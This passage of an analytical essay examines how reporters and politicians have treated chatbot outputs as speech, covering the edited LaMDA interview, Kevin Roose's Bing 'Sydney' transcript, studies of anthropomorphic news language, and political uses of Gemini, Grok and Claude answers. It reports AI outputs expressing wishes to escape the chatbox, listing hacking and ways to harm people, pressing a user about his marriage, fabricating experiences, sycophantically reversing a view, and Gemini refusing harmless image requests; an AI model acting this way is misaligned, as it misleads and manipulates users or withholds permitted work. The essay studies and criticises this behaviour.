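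Lemoine and an unnamed colleague made the case to others at Google in a confidential document, *Is LaMDA Sentient?*, which consists mostly of an interview with the system. Lemoine posted the interview on Medium on 11 June 2022, the day The Washington Post broke the story. His public version (Lemoine, 2022) has a short introductory note instead of the document's full methodology section, which described how the interview was edited.

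| | Note for colleagues | Note for the public |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | Four by Lemoine on 28 March 2022, five by his colleague on 30 March | "Several distinct chat sessions" |
| Main purpose of the editing | To make the text short enough to read in one sitting | Readability and fluidity |
| Order of the exchanges | Sometimes changed | Not mentioned |
| Human prompts | Some edited, with a label on each | Some edited, with a label on each |
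| LaMDA's replies | Verbatim, but with some successive replies joined together | Never edited |
| Full original conversations | Linked | Not mentioned |

The missing details affect how the interview reads. When LaMDA stopped and Lemoine or his colleague typed "continue" or "go on", they sometimes joined the replies, so an answer can look more sustained than it was. Because the order was changed, readers can't treat the progression from language to feelings to the soul as LaMDA's own train of thought. The colleagues' version also included a warning that LaMDA took on personas whose properties could vary between conversations, so the interview, drawn from nine conversations, may present several characters as one speaker.

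Even so, Lemoine was more open than either publication. He put the public note at the top rather than the bottom, labeled 18 prompts as edited, and gave colleagues what they needed to compare the interview with the logs. The public could not make that comparison because the conversations took place on an internal demonstration page.

### A question that invites its answer

Near the start of the interview, Lemoine told LaMDA he was generally assuming that it would like more people at Google to know it was sentient, and asked whether this was true. The reply was "Absolutely. I want everyone to understand that I am, in fact, a person."

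The question is whether LaMDA wants others to know it is sentient, which presupposes that it is. Answering "yes" or "no" would leave that assumption in place, and to reject it LaMDA would have had to contradict a user who had just proposed a joint project. Language models readily go along with a user's stated view, so one would expect roughly this reply whether or not LaMDA had any experiences, and it is weak evidence either way. The question is also labeled "[edited]", so the printed wording is not exactly what LaMDA received.

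Later prompts also encouraged LaMDA to present itself as a person. Lemoine told it that the purpose of the conversation was "to convince more engineers that you are a person". His colleague compared it to Johnny 5, a film robot that becomes conscious and struggles to convince people of it. LaMDA's output soon included "I need more of Johnny 5's friends." When the colleague asked "Do you crave more interaction?", the answer began "Yes, I crave that very much."

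Janelle Shane, who writes about the oddities of AI, showed that a model's output can follow even an absurd premise of this kind. For *Interview with a squirrel*, published on AI Weirdness, she wrote an introduction describing GPT-3 as an advanced AI "who is secretly a squirrel" and then asked it, as a reporter, what that was like. GPT-3 generated "It is very exciting being a squirrel", and went on to describe running, jumping and eating. The example shows that a system can produce a fluent first-person description of an inner life that is not true of it. However, Shane used a different model and a much blunter prompt than Lemoine did, and her example doesn't prove that LaMDA lacked feelings.

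The interview contains similar evidence. When asked what gave it joy, LaMDA produced "Spending time with friends and family". It described going days without talking to anyone and getting lonely, but a moment later denied experiencing that kind of separation. Lemoine pointed out that LaMDA often described things it had never done, such as being in a classroom, and asked whether it realized that it was making up stories. LaMDA replied that the stories were attempts to empathize, but this was another self-report, with nothing outside the conversation to support it. GPT-3's article in The Guardian had likewise included a complaint about editors who had killed its earlier op-eds.

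Lemoine did ask some skeptical questions, including whether he might be "projecting or anthropomorphizing". When LaMDA's output suggested checking its code for variables that kept track of emotions, he answered that nobody knew how to find such things among billions of weights. He told colleagues in his document that they could not yet settle definitively whether LaMDA was sentient, and asked them to examine the question. But an interview meant to persuade them was a poor way to examine it. A fairer test would have repeated the interview, assuming in half the runs that LaMDA wanted people to know it was *not* sentient, and counted the replies. Even that test would have measured only LaMDA's behavior, leaving open whether it had experiences.

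### The Washington Post's story and its retellings

The Post reported Lemoine's belief, his dispute with Google and his suspension, and most outlets that followed it attributed the claim to him. Axios did so in its headline, *Chatbot AI has a mind of its own, Google engineer claims* (2022), and reported in the first sentence that Google considered him mistaken. Two days after the Post's story, Kahn (2022) wrote in *A.I. experts say the Google researcher's claim that his chatbot became 'sentient'* that if AI researchers could agree on one thing, it was that Lemoine was wrong. This was a better start than that of GPT-3's article, where readers had to scroll to the end of the page to find a doubt.

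The story still lost details as it spread. The Post had quoted Lemoine comparing LaMDA to a seven- or eight-year-old who happened to know physics. Prater (2022), in *Google employee reportedly put on leave after claiming chatbot became sentient*, put the child in the headline, but Lemoine's sentence began with the condition "If I didn't know exactly what it was". In BBC Science Focus' *If a chatbot became sentient we'd need to care for it*, LaMDA "tells Lemoine" that it is aware of its existence, but it was answering the unnamed colleague, who had asked about "the nature of your consciousness/sentience". The same passage quotes LaMDA's wish for everyone to understand that it is a person, but omits the leading question. The philosophers Curtis and Savulescu, in *Is Google's LaMDA conscious?*, printed the question with the answer, so readers could see what had prompted it.

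Follow-up stories reported the editing. Futurism, crediting Insider, warned readers that Lemoine had edited the transcript considerably. TweakTown used the confidential document to report the nine conversations, but it misdated the second set to the day after the first instead of 30 March. Skeptics made errors too. In the introduction to the squirrel interview, Shane names GPT-3 instead of LaMDA as the model that had swayed Lemoine.

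The quotations reached more people than the notes explaining how they had been edited. Lemoine's post described the editing in its first lines, but someone who read a single quotation in a news story depended on what the reporter had kept. This is the main weakness of the defence that The Economist, The Guardian and Lemoine all disclosed their editing. Each gave some account of it and published sentences that a model had really produced, but even a careful reader of the notes could not recover the rejected answers or the original order.

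Lemoine, who had talked with LaMDA himself, approached Congress before the Post published its story, so the coverage did not prompt him. Google placed him on leave in early June for breaching confidentiality, and *LaMDA Comes Alive?* lists among the reasons that he had hired a lawyer to defend LaMDA's right to exist and had been in contact with the US House Judiciary Committee. He was already on leave when he posted the conversations on Medium, although Prater, like Curtis and Savulescu, writes that the leave followed their publication.

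Lemoine later gave interviews to Bloomberg and Fox News, and in Mind Matters News' *A Chat with Blake Lemoine on Google and AI Sentience* (2023) he argued that the public should have a voice in such technology. The reports on LaMDA contain no mention of a hearing, inquiry or bill in response to his claim, but most of them appeared within days, too early to include a slower reaction from officials.

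## Bing's "Sydney" and the spread of "AI said" after ChatGPT

Reporters covering LaMDA had to rely on Lemoine's conversations with it, but after ChatGPT's release they could talk to chatbots themselves. In the best-known of these conversations, on 14 February 2023, Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at The New York Times, spent the evening typing to the new chatbot in Microsoft's search engine, Bing. The Times published the whole exchange, so readers could see what Roose had typed before the chatbot's most startling lines. Researchers have since analyzed thousands of articles to measure how often the news presents AI as a speaker, although their methods miss many instances.

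### Two hours with Sydney

Microsoft had announced the chatbot, which used OpenAI's technology, at the start of the month and had given journalists and other testers early access. Roose told The Ringer (2023) that he had seen screenshots of its odd replies and wanted to test its boundaries. The conversation lasted about two hours and ran to about 10,000 words.

The first replies were formal and described Bing as "a chat mode of Microsoft Bing search". Roose then asked how it felt about its rules and what new ability it would like. In a close reading of the transcript, *YES! YES! I absolutely love this insight!*, Roine, Refsum and Rettberg (2026) observe that the replies became emotional and repetitive after four questions that took feelings or wishes for granted. One of these replies expressed a wish to see the northern lights.

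Roose also asked whether Bing had what Carl Jung called a "shadow self", the part of a person that holds repressed desires. *‘I want to be alive 😈’* (Pringle, 2023) quotes lines from Bing's response, including "I want to escape the chatbox". Bing then listed destructive acts, such as hacking websites and deleting data.

When Roose asked who had trained the chatbot, the output listed Alice, Bob and Carol, which are stock names in textbook examples. He asked for their surnames and got Smith, Jones and Lee, with an anecdote about each. He then asked whether these were their real names, because he couldn't find them on the companies' websites. The next reply matched his suspicion, with claims that the names were false and the trainers were hiding their identities. Neither answer is evidence of who worked on Bing. Roose later suggested that the trainers were probably scared the chatbot would become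 too powerful and betray them. The reply again matched his suggestion and listed three ways the chatbot could harm people.

Eventually the chatbot generated a question about whether Roose trusted and liked it. He typed "i trust you and i like you!", and the response included "I'm Sydney, and I'm in love with you!" Sydney was the developers' code name for the project. In his column, Roose wrote that the declaration came "out of nowhere". Few people would expect that response to "i like you", but he had just expressed affection after a long series of prompts that treated the program as someone with secrets and feelings.

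When Roose objected that he was happily married, the chatbot generated "You're married, but you're not happy." By his account, such talk filled the last third of the conversation. Roine and colleagues think he broke the pattern by asking Bing to switch back to search mode and help him buy a rake, which got a businesslike answer. Roose told The Ringer that the declarations went on until he gave up and ended the chat.

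### What readers could check

Unlike The Guardian and Lemoine, the Times published a single conversation with the prompts included. Readers could see that Roose had introduced the rules, the shadow self and the trainers' fear of betrayal, while the turn to love came from the model's output. They could also see that the story about Alice, Bob and Carol changed as soon as he doubted it. Roose acknowledged that he had tried to push the system out of its comfort zone, and readers could judge from the transcript how hard he had pushed.

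Other reporters could use it too. By the next morning, Pringle had gone through the topics in order for Fortune, including the shadow-self question. Yet the headline described Bing as "now telling users it loves them", although the conversation was with one user.

The transcript is weaker evidence of why the model produced each line. Roine and colleagues argue that Roose's prompts activated familiar plots, first the machine that rebels and then the machine that falls in love. This fits how language models continue a text and Microsoft's explanation, quoted in Engadget's *Microsoft explains Bing's bizarre AI chat behavior*, that the model sometimes reflects the tone of the questions. But we can't tell from a single run whether Roose's "i like you" affected the replies, and the transcript doesn't include Microsoft's system prompt. Bing's safety filter also deleted one answer, about how it would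 hack into computer systems, while the model was still generating it.

The transcript also can't show how often this happened. Roose had been testing Bing for about a week and called this his "big breakthrough conversation", so he published the most striking of several sessions. The transcript is good evidence that a persistent tester could get such output from a product Microsoft was preparing for the public, but not of what an ordinary user should expect. Other people's screenshots suggest that hostile replies could follow much milder prompts. In one that Roose and his interviewer discussed, a user asked where *Avatar 2* was showing. The chatbot gave the year as 2022, and when the user corrected it, it generated a demand for an apology and the line "I have been a good Bing."

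*Stop Pretending Chatbots Have Feelings*, an essay on media coverage of AI, argues that the Sydney story became one about "a lovelorn AI" when it should have been about Microsoft's failure to test its product before release. A full transcript doesn't prevent this, because it documents only what the product did. Learning about the company's decisions took separate reporting. Eight days after Roose's column, Mollman (2023), in *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’*, reported that Sydney had rattled users months before the launch, which raises the question of what Microsoft had learned from them.

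The coverage may also have affected later chatbots. *AI Gossip* (2025) recounts that when people asked for opinions of Roose, chatbots with no connection to Bing often began with facts about his career and then criticized him. Google's Gemini produced a complaint about his "focus on sensationalism", and one long rant ended "I hate Kevin Roose". The chatbots most likely responded this way because their training data included articles about Sydney or because they found such articles through web search. A reporter who presented such a reply as a machine's grudge would therefore be partly repeating earlier press coverage.

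### Microsoft shortens the conversations

On the evening of Wednesday 15 February, the day after Roose's conversation, Microsoft warned that Bing could become repetitive or respond to provocation in sessions of 15 or more questions. Roose's column appeared the next morning, according to GeekWire. On Friday, Microsoft limited users to five turns per session and 50 per day, where a turn is one question and one reply. Roose remembered an earlier cap of about 11 responses, but Microsoft's announcement, *The new Bing & Edge*, doesn't mention one. By late March, Microsoft had raised the limits to 20 turns per session and 200 per day, according to Pureinfotech's *Microsoft ups Bing AI chats per session and day limits* (2023).

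Microsoft attributed the cap on Bing chats to testers' feedback and said that very long chats can confuse the model. The company added that most users found their answers within five turns and that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. Reuters reported in *Microsoft limits Bing chats to 5 questions per session* that the decision came days after media reports that some of Bing's answers were potentially dangerous.

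The Wednesday post shows that Microsoft had identified long chats as a problem before the public read Roose's column. However, Roose had taken his conversation to the company before publication and found it "clearly surprised", so his questions may have influenced Microsoft before any article did. Mollman (2023) quotes Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, as saying that teasing the model down a "hallucinatory path" moves it further from reality, and that the company might experiment with shorter conversations. The coverage probably hastened the cap, but other users' screenshots added to the pressure, and nothing in the public record separates their effects.

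Microsoft took the output as evidence of how its product behaved in long sessions. It responded by clearing the model's input after every fifth turn, which addresses that behavior whether or not the program wanted to escape.

### Counting AI as a speaker

*How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) studies how ChatGPT's release changed news about AI. The researchers collected 5,846 articles from 18 of the most visited English-language news sites, published in the six months before and the six months after the launch on 30 November 2022. A program labeled the kind of situation each sentence describes and the role of each participant. In "Artists warn against using AI-generated images", for example, the situation is a warning and the artists are the speakers. The researchers then selected sentences in which "AI" was labeled as a thinker or a speaker.

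| | Six months before launch | Six months after launch |
|---|---|---|
| Articles per month | 132 | 842 |
| Sentences with AI as thinker or speaker | 190 | 1,011 |
| Share of all sentences mentioning AI | 3.22% | 2.33% |
| Sentences in which AI makes a statement | 12 | 119 |
| Sentences in which AI gives a reply | 9 | 146 |

The number of sentences that present AI as a thinker or speaker rose more than fivefold after ChatGPT's launch, but their share of all sentences about AI fell by more than a quarter, because sentences about AI multiplied about sevenfold. The share measures how often journalists use such wording when they write about AI, so a critic would need it to show that reporters' habits got worse. General news readers were still far more likely to come across such a sentence after the launch, and research on how exposure could have shaped beliefs needs the number.

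A fad in the earlier period accounts for much of the fall. In the summer of 2022, new image generators inspired stories such as "Here's what AI thinks she'll look like at 50". Two annotators, working separately, counted 42 and 48 sentences of this kind among the 190 earlier ones, and 11 and 17 in a sample of 200 later ones. Without these sentences, the share would have fallen from about 2.5% to 2.2%.

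Among roles that occurred at least nine times before the launch, only making a statement and giving a reply increased in share. But the baseline was small, with 12 and 9 sentences respectively before the launch. If nothing had changed, chance alone would produce a difference as large as the one for statements 45% of the time and as large as the one for replies 3% of the time. Ryazanov and colleagues required a probability below 1%, a sensible precaution when testing more than 20 roles at once, so neither increase was statistically significant.

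The hand coding gives clearer support. One annotator, a computer scientist, judged that 11 of the 190 earlier sentences described AI as communicating or producing language, compared with 40 of the 200 later ones. The other, a social scientist, counted 19 and 53. As a share of all sentences about AI, this is an increase from about 0.2% or 0.3% to about 0.5% or 0.6%. The two agreed on the broad category of only 65% of the earlier sentences and 59.5% of the later ones, so the exact levels are doubtful. Even so, both found that "AI said" and similar phrases had become about twice as common.

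Even these figures leave out most of what Roose and his imitators wrote. The search accepted "AI" with at most a few characters on either side, so it found "the AI wrote" but missed "ChatGPT said", "the chatbot admitted", "it apologized" and any story that called the program only Bing or Sydney. Ryazanov and colleagues looked separately at ChatGPT and found that its most common roles mostly involved communication, such as receiving a request or giving a reply, whereas "AI" appeared more often as a tool or a topic. This suggests the news described named chatbots as speaking more often than it did AI in general. The sample also excluded subscription sites, so it contains no articles from the websites of The New York Times or The Washington Post.

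### Who else was speaking

People made nearly all the statements in these articles. The labeling program found 13,004 statements in the later period, and "AI" was the speaker in 119 sentences. References to executives, politicians and other leaders rose from 303 to 3,944, growing faster than the coverage as a whole. Ryazanov and colleagues conclude that industry and government leaders became more prominent after ChatGPT, though they didn't code who made each statement.

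Earlier studies had found that AI coverage relied on a narrow set of sources. Brennen and colleagues, who examined 30 years of American and British coverage, reported in 2019 that the ten most-cited AI scholars took up 70% of the media space. Women made up only 6% of the experts in that sample, and researchers with industry ties had an advantage over academics. Nguyen and Hekman also found that a single reporter, Cade Metz, had written more than 200 of the 3,098 articles they collected from four outlets.

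These findings complicate the complaint that quoting chatbots lets companies avoid responsibility. A reporter who drops "Grok apologized" and calls the company gets a speaker who can answer for the product, but may also give more space to an industry that already had plenty. Quoting an executive makes clear who is responsible for the words, but an independent expert may be better at judging whether they are true.

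Coverage also increasingly presented AI as a danger in the same months. The annotators coded 200 sentences about risk from each period. One found that 35% of the earlier sentences and 64% of the later ones described AI as the source of the danger, and the other found 31% and 67.5%. Mentions of broad or unspecified threats roughly doubled. Sydney's talk of breaking free was consistent with this change, but coverage of fraud and cheating at school was also growing, and the study doesn't test whether quotations from chatbots contributed.

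### Headlines and the papers behind them

Journalists may take some of this language from scientists. To compare the two, Cheng, Gligorić and colleagues (2024), in *ANTHROSCORE*, devised an automatic measure of how human a piece of writing makes a technology seem. They hide a word such as "system" or "model" in a sentence and have a language model estimate which pronoun would fill the gap. The sentence's score is

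A = log(P_human / P_non-human)

Here P_human is the total probability of pronouns such as "he" and "she", and P_non-human is the total probability of pronouns such as "it". The logarithm is natural, so a score of 0 means both kinds are equally likely, and a score of 1 means human pronouns are about 2.7 times as likely as non-human ones. A random sample of sentences averaged −3.28, which corresponds to non-human pronouns being about 27 times as likely as human ones.

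The researchers applied the measure to about 600,000 abstracts of computer science and statistics papers, and to the titles and opening lines of 13,719 news articles that cited some of those papers. The headlines scored higher than the abstracts, even when compared only with those of the papers the articles cited. "Say" was among the verbs that distinguished news sentences that humanized technology, along with "hire", "beat", "encounter" and "fool". But the trends held when the researchers removed sentences with reporting verbs, so headline writers also humanize technology in ways other than adding "says".

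Human-like wording in the abstracts increased between 2007 and 2023, but the headlines showed no statistically significant increase. By this measure, the news was already humanizing technology before chatbots arrived. The score is only a rough guide because it depends on grammar and context, not on whether a sentence is misleading. One high-scoring news example begins "Large language models don't actually think". Headlines and abstracts are also different kinds of writing, since abstracts typically use phrases such as "we propose a model", while headlines need a subject that does something. The headline search used general terms such as "algorithm" and "software", so it could miss a headline about what "ChatGPT says".

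For *Exploring Supervised Approaches to the Detection of Anthropomorphic Language*, Shardlow, Williams and colleagues (2025) had three students and a senior academic classify by hand every claim in 49 articles that BBC News, The New York Times and The Register published in May and June 2023. They found some anthropomorphic language in 43 of the articles (88%), but none in 75.5% of the claims. The percentages differ because a single instance was enough for an article to be counted, and longer articles have more chances to contain one.

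The first group also includes mild cases such as "the model learnt", which a specialist would read as a technical term. Explicit anthropomorphism, the researchers' term for the use of verbs such as "says", "writes", "understands" and "knows", is the category closest to quotation. It covers 55 of the 756 news claims (7.3%), compared with 2.9% of the claims in research abstracts. Nearly half the articles contained at least one such claim. The published figures don't separate "says" from "knows", although a reader might take "says" as a figure of speech and "knows" as a fact about the machine.

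*AI as We Describe It* (2025) compared portrayals of language models in health across news, research publicity, YouTube, TikTok and Reddit, and found generally low levels of anthropomorphism. Research publicity had the lowest, news and YouTube were in the middle, and TikTok and Reddit varied most, with some strongly human-like portrayals. This ranking might not hold for other subjects, since stories about medical uses may be more sober than stories about a chatbot in love.

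### Rare verbs and missing quotations

The largest search suggests that reporters seldom describe AI as having a mind. Aune and colleagues (2025) looked for mental verbs next to "AI" and "ChatGPT" in a news corpus of more than 20 billion words and found "ChatGPT knows" only 32 times. One of the researchers, Jo Mackiewicz, told News From The States that such pairs were less frequent than earlier research and opinion pieces had suggested. Some of the pairs did not imply a mind at all. "AI needs", for instance, can introduce a technical requirement, much as a car needs fuel.

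It would be fairer to compare the 32 with the number of sentences that have ChatGPT as their subject than with the whole corpus, because nearly all of those 20 billion words have nothing to do with ChatGPT. The team also searched for what Mackiewicz called "verbs that reflect cognition", such as "learns", "means" and "understands", and not for speech verbs such as "said". The study is therefore evidence against the charge that reporters routinely describe AI as thinking, but it doesn't measure how often they quote it.

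None of these studies counts news reports that present a chatbot's output as a statement by a source. To do so, researchers would have to search for product names and pronouns as well as "AI", and separate headlines from body text. They would also have to record whether the article gives the prompt, how many times the reporter tried it, and whether anyone at the company confirmed the claim. Two stories might both report that "Bing's chatbot said it was in love", one above a full transcript and the other without it. They use the same speech verb, but only the story with the transcript lets readers see that Roose had typed "i like you" just before.

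The articles that Ryazanov and colleagues studied end in May 2023, those Shardlow and colleagues studied end in June, and the papers whose coverage Cheng and colleagues examined end in September. All three samples therefore also miss the 2025 and 2026 headlines about Grok's apologies.

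## Chatbot answers as evidence in political disputes, 2023 to 2026

Political campaigners used chatbots' answers as proof of what the companies behind them believed. In 2023, according to the Daily Dot (2024), someone asked ChatGPT whether it would utter a racial slur to prevent a nuclear war, and its answer was that using one was never permissible. This is a trick question, because the sensible answer breaks a rule that OpenAI trained the model to follow. A year later someone asked Google's Gemini a similar trick question, and in July 2025 President Donald Trump signed an executive order that included what appears to be a paraphrase of Gemini's answer.

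### Gemini's pictures and its answer about nuclear war

Google added image generation to Gemini at the start of February 2024. Within three weeks, a viral post on X showed Gemini's response to a request for "a portrait of a Founding Father of America": four men in colonial dress, including a Black man, an Asian man and a Native American in a headdress. The Anchorage Daily News (2024) reported that Elon Musk and the psychologist Jordan Peterson spread this and similar posts, and that the New York Post printed one of the images. Another user asked for a pope and got a Black man and a South Asian woman. Google then stopped Gemini from generating pictures of people.

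Most of these examples came from users who posted their most striking results, but Fox News Digital tested Gemini more systematically. Fox Business' *Google apologizes after new Gemini AI refuses to show pictures* describes how reporters asked for images that "celebrate the diversity and achievements" of one racial group after another. Gemini supplied images for Black people, Native Americans and Asians. For white people, it wrote that it was "hesitant" because the media had historically favored white people. The reporters wrote that they had tested Gemini "multiple times" with similar results, but gave no count. Since only the group changed from one prompt to the next, this is good evidence that the product treated the groups unequally.

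In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024), Google senior vice president Prabhakar Raghavan attributed Gemini's image errors to two faults. Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people but had not allowed for requests where a range was plainly wrong. The model had also become more cautious than intended and refused harmless prompts. Raghavan wrote that Google never wanted Gemini to refuse to create images of any group. In a memo reproduced in Slashdot's *Google CEO Calls AI Tool's Controversial Responses 'Completely Unacceptable'*, chief executive Sundar Pichai acknowledged that some of Gemini's text and image responses had "shown bias".

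The text answer that ended up in the executive order is less well documented. On 24 February an X user called The Rabbit Hole asked Gemini whether it was okay to misgender Caitlyn Jenner, a transgender woman, to stop a nuclear apocalypse. To misgender someone is to refer to them as a gender they don't identify with. The user summed up the reply as "Nope". The full reply, printed in The New American's *Google AI*, begins with "No" but then calls the question complex and a nuclear apocalypse devastating. It allows that some people might feel misgendering was justified in that case, and later states "There is no right or wrong answer". The New American's headline said Google's AI considered misgendering "Worse Than Nuclear War", but the reply doesn't make that comparison. TechRound reported that Gemini had said such misgendering was "never" acceptable, so either Gemini gave different users different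 answers or someone simplified one of them.

Musk blamed the reply on Google's "woke bureaucratic blob". Robert Graham, a technology expert, then asked the same question of Grok, which Musk's company promotes as an alternative to "woke" chatbots. Grok's reply, as quoted by the Daily Dot, ruled out misgendering Jenner "to stop a nuclear apocalypse or for any other reason". Some users got more nuanced replies from Grok, though one of these still said that misgendering was never acceptable.

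Graham's test is a useful control because Grok gave nearly the same answer as Google's model. It is more plausible that both models had learned a general rule against misgendering and applied it to an absurd case than that the answer revealed the politics of Google's staff. If it did, Grok's answer would have to reveal the same politics at xAI, which few of Google's accusers believed. For the same reason, stories that cite Grok against Musk, its owner, can show that it behaves as he accuses others' products of behaving, but not what he or his engineers think.

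### Three examples in an executive order

Trump's order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025) requires federal agencies to buy only language models that meet the principles of "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". It justifies this with three examples but gives no model, prompt or date for any of them.

| Example in the order | Closest output on record | Prompt and number of tries |
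|---|---|---|
| A model changed the race or sex of the Pope, the Founding Fathers and Vikings | Gemini's pictures from February 2024 | Several users' prompts, including "a portrait of a Founding Father of America"; total tries unknown |
| A model refused images celebrating white people's achievements but made them for other races | Gemini's "hesitant" reply to Fox News Digital | The same request for each group; "multiple" tries with similar results |
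| A model asserted that a user should not misgender someone even to stop a nuclear apocalypse | Gemini's reply that began with "No" and later left the decision to the individual | A question about Caitlyn Jenner; one screenshot |

The order introduces its three examples with "one major AI model", "another AI model" and "yet another case", so readers can't tell which products it means. The wording suggests a problem across the industry, but all three examples match outputs from Gemini in a single month. Other products did show some of the same faults. Fox Business' *Racial bias in artificial intelligence* compares four chatbots and reports that Microsoft's Copilot also failed to produce images celebrating white people's achievements, while ChatGPT's attempt showed planets, books and a strand of DNA but no people. TechRepublic's *Trump Exec Order Mandates No 'Woke' AI in Government* links the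 first example to Meta's image tool as well as Gemini.

The first two examples describe the outputs fairly. The third reports the opening of Gemini's answer but omits the later part that retracts it. The order also says Gemini produced the historical images because the model "was trained to prioritize DEI requirements at the cost of accuracy" (DEI stands for diversity, equity and inclusion). Google's account partly supports this. Its staff tuned the feature for diversity, but the company described the inaccuracy as a mistake. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, a Trump adviser, insisted on a podcast that it was "100% intentional". He said the system contained an override requiring everybody to be Black, which is hard to reconcile with pictures of Asian and Native American Founding Fathers.

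Even if accurate, the examples would be weak evidence about the products the government was about to buy. They were 17 months old, and Google had long since withdrawn and fixed the image tool. Two of the three concern images, but the order's rules apply to language models and leave later guidance to decide whether to cover other kinds of model. All three examples also point in one political direction. Earlier that month, xAI had rushed to remove antisemitic posts in which Grok praised Adolf Hitler, but the order doesn't mention them.

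The order, however, belongs in the strongest grade of evidence that publicized outputs reached policy, because it is an official text that cites them. Press reports trace much of the path from the outputs to the order. *Trump's 'AI Action Plan' to mix tech industry wishlist* (O'Brien and Swenson, 2025) traces the criticism of "woke AI" by David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, to the February 2024 pictures. Musk, Vice President JD Vance and Republican lawmakers then used what became known as the "Black George Washington" episode as a cautionary tale, though the user had not asked for Washington in the recorded prompt. Michigan Public (2025) reported that by July 2025 Sacks and another White House adviser, Sriram Krishnan, were focusing on policies to counter such episodes.

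It is harder to say whether the order would have existed without Gemini. Republicans had complained for years that social media companies suppressed conservative views, and Michigan Public likens the campaign against "woke AI" to those complaints. Sacks credited the activist Christopher Rufo, who had fought DEI programs at colleges and workplaces, with helping to draft the order, according to the Associated Press story *Trump's order to block 'woke' AI in government* (MarketBeat, 2025). The people behind the order already opposed DEI elsewhere and might well have extended that opposition to AI anyway. The pictures probably determined when they did so and what they complained about. The misgendering answer looks more like an illustration of their complaint than a cause of the order, though Gizmodo notes that the question had become a litmus test among Trump's supporters.

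The order's remedy doesn't depend on striking examples of chatbot answers, and the order sets no test questions or tolerated failure rate. Vendors can meet part of the neutrality requirement by disclosing a system prompt, specifications or evaluations, which are better evidence of a company's choices than a screenshot. Neil Chilson, a Republican former chief technologist at the Federal Trade Commission, called this "pretty light touch". Jim Secreto, a former Biden administration official, thought the threat of losing contracts would still push companies to censor themselves.

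The "woke" label also lasted longer than the outputs that had made it popular. In March 2026, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the White House was preparing an order to remove Anthropic's AI from the federal government, after Trump said his administration would not use "woke" AI. Anthropic was by then suing the Pentagon for designating it a supply chain risk, so the more obvious cause of the order is a dispute with the company rather than anything Claude had generated.

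### Missouri and the ranking of presidents

Two weeks before Trump's order, Missouri's attorney general demanded documents from Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta over how their chatbots responded to one question. On 23 June 2025, researchers at MRC Free Speech America, a project of the conservative Media Research Center, had asked six chatbots for a best-to-worst ranking of the five most recent presidents, "specifically in regards to antisemitism". Gemini, ChatGPT and Meta AI put Trump last, Grok and the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek put him first, and Copilot would not answer. MRC Free Speech America (2025) reports one response per chatbot and does not mention repeating the question.

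MRC published its prompt and every chatbot's result, including the two that favored Trump, which makes its report more informative than a single screenshot. But its question was ambiguous. A president could be ranked on how hard he fought antisemitism, how much he tolerated it, or how much of it there was during his term. MRC itself switched between these readings. It praised Trump for moving the US embassy in Israel to Jerusalem, then faulted two chatbots for ranking Joe Biden first, citing a rise in antisemitic incidents from 2,026 in 2020 to 9,354 in 2024.

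Meta AI's answer shows how much the ambiguity matters. It ranked Trump last for "overreach", citing his threat to end Harvard's tax-exempt status over alleged antisemitism. According to MRC's own report, Meta AI had marked him down for opposing antisemitism too strongly. Yet MRC said on X, in a post the Washington Examiner reproduced, that all three chatbots had called Trump "the most anti-Semitic of the last five presidents".

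The attorney general made the next error in a letter to Microsoft dated 9 July. Bailey (2025) wrote that three chatbots, "including Microsoft's own Copilot", had rated Trump "dead last". The only evidence cited is the MRC report, linked in a footnote, and according to that report Copilot was the chatbot that refused to answer. Bailey's office therefore asked Microsoft for all records explaining a ranking that, on that evidence, Copilot had never produced. In its press release, Missouri Attorney General's *Attorney General Bailey Fights To Expose Big Tech Censorship Of President Trump*, the office accused Copilot of a "deeply misleading" answer but named only the other three chatbots as having ranked Trump last.

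The letters rely on Missouri's consumer protection law. Bailey argued that companies advertise their chatbots as neutral, so biased answers may deceive customers. In Platformer's *The campaign to make it illegal for ChatGPT to criticize Trump*, Genevieve Lakier of the University of Chicago Law School said that an official who can enforce such a law cannot use that power to pressure companies to change how their products rank a president. Evelyn Douek of Stanford Law School found the fraud theory ridiculous but said that winning in court may not be the aim, since embarrassing internal emails would also be useful.

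The link between the chatbots' answers and the official action is again well documented, because the letters quote the prompt and describe the answers. The action was also unusually quick, with the letters coming 16 days after the test. But Bailey's office had been fighting what it called censorship by technology companies since 2022, and it presented the letters in its press release as a continuation of that campaign. In March, Representative Jim Jordan had subpoenaed 16 technology companies about AI and censorship. The rankings gave Bailey a specific complaint and a list of companies to send it to. He sent no letter to xAI, though Grok was generating antisemitic posts that same week.

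### A senator interviews Claude

Politicians on the left have also cited chatbot answers as evidence. On 19 March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders published a nine-minute video of himself questioning Claude about AI and privacy. In his caption, reproduced in Vox Populi's *Senator Bernie Sanders* (2026), he wrote that what "an AI agent says about the dangers of AI is shocking". The video had more than two million views within four days.

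Sanders first asked Claude what would surprise Americans about how AI companies collect information. Claude replied that companies collect people's browsing history, location and purchases and feed them into AI systems to build detailed profiles. People can check such claims without Claude. The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Sen. Sanders Talks to Claude About AI and Privacy*, judged its answers "actually pretty good on the issues". Mike Masnick objected in Techdirt (2026) that the reply described data brokers and advertising companies, whereas Anthropic sells subscriptions and access to its models. He thought laws based on this confusion would fail to address any of these businesses.

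In the most revealing exchange, Sanders asked Claude about a moratorium on new data centers. Claude's first answer covered the trade-offs and suggested that strict rules on data collection might work better. Sanders replied that AI companies were spending hundreds of millions of dollars to prevent such rules, and asked again. The second answer began "You're absolutely right, Senator. I was being naive about the political reality" and endorsed the moratorium.

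Masnick calls this sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with the user. He may well be right, but the exchange alone can't prove it, because Sanders gave a reason as well as expressing displeasure, and a person might also change their mind on hearing that reason. A fair test would restart the conversation, answer Claude's first reply with an equally good argument against a moratorium, and see whether the output moved as far the other way. Sanders's video doesn't show whether his team tried other prompts beforehand or what instructions Claude had received.

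Others did vary who was asking. Gizmodo reports that when a user named Will Manidis posed as the president instead of as Sanders, Claude's output played down how much data AI companies collect. Masnick told Claude that he meant to show how silly the exercise was, then interviewed it himself. The output defended Anthropic's privacy practices and criticized Sanders's leading questions. Masnick warned readers not to trust his interview any more than the senator's.

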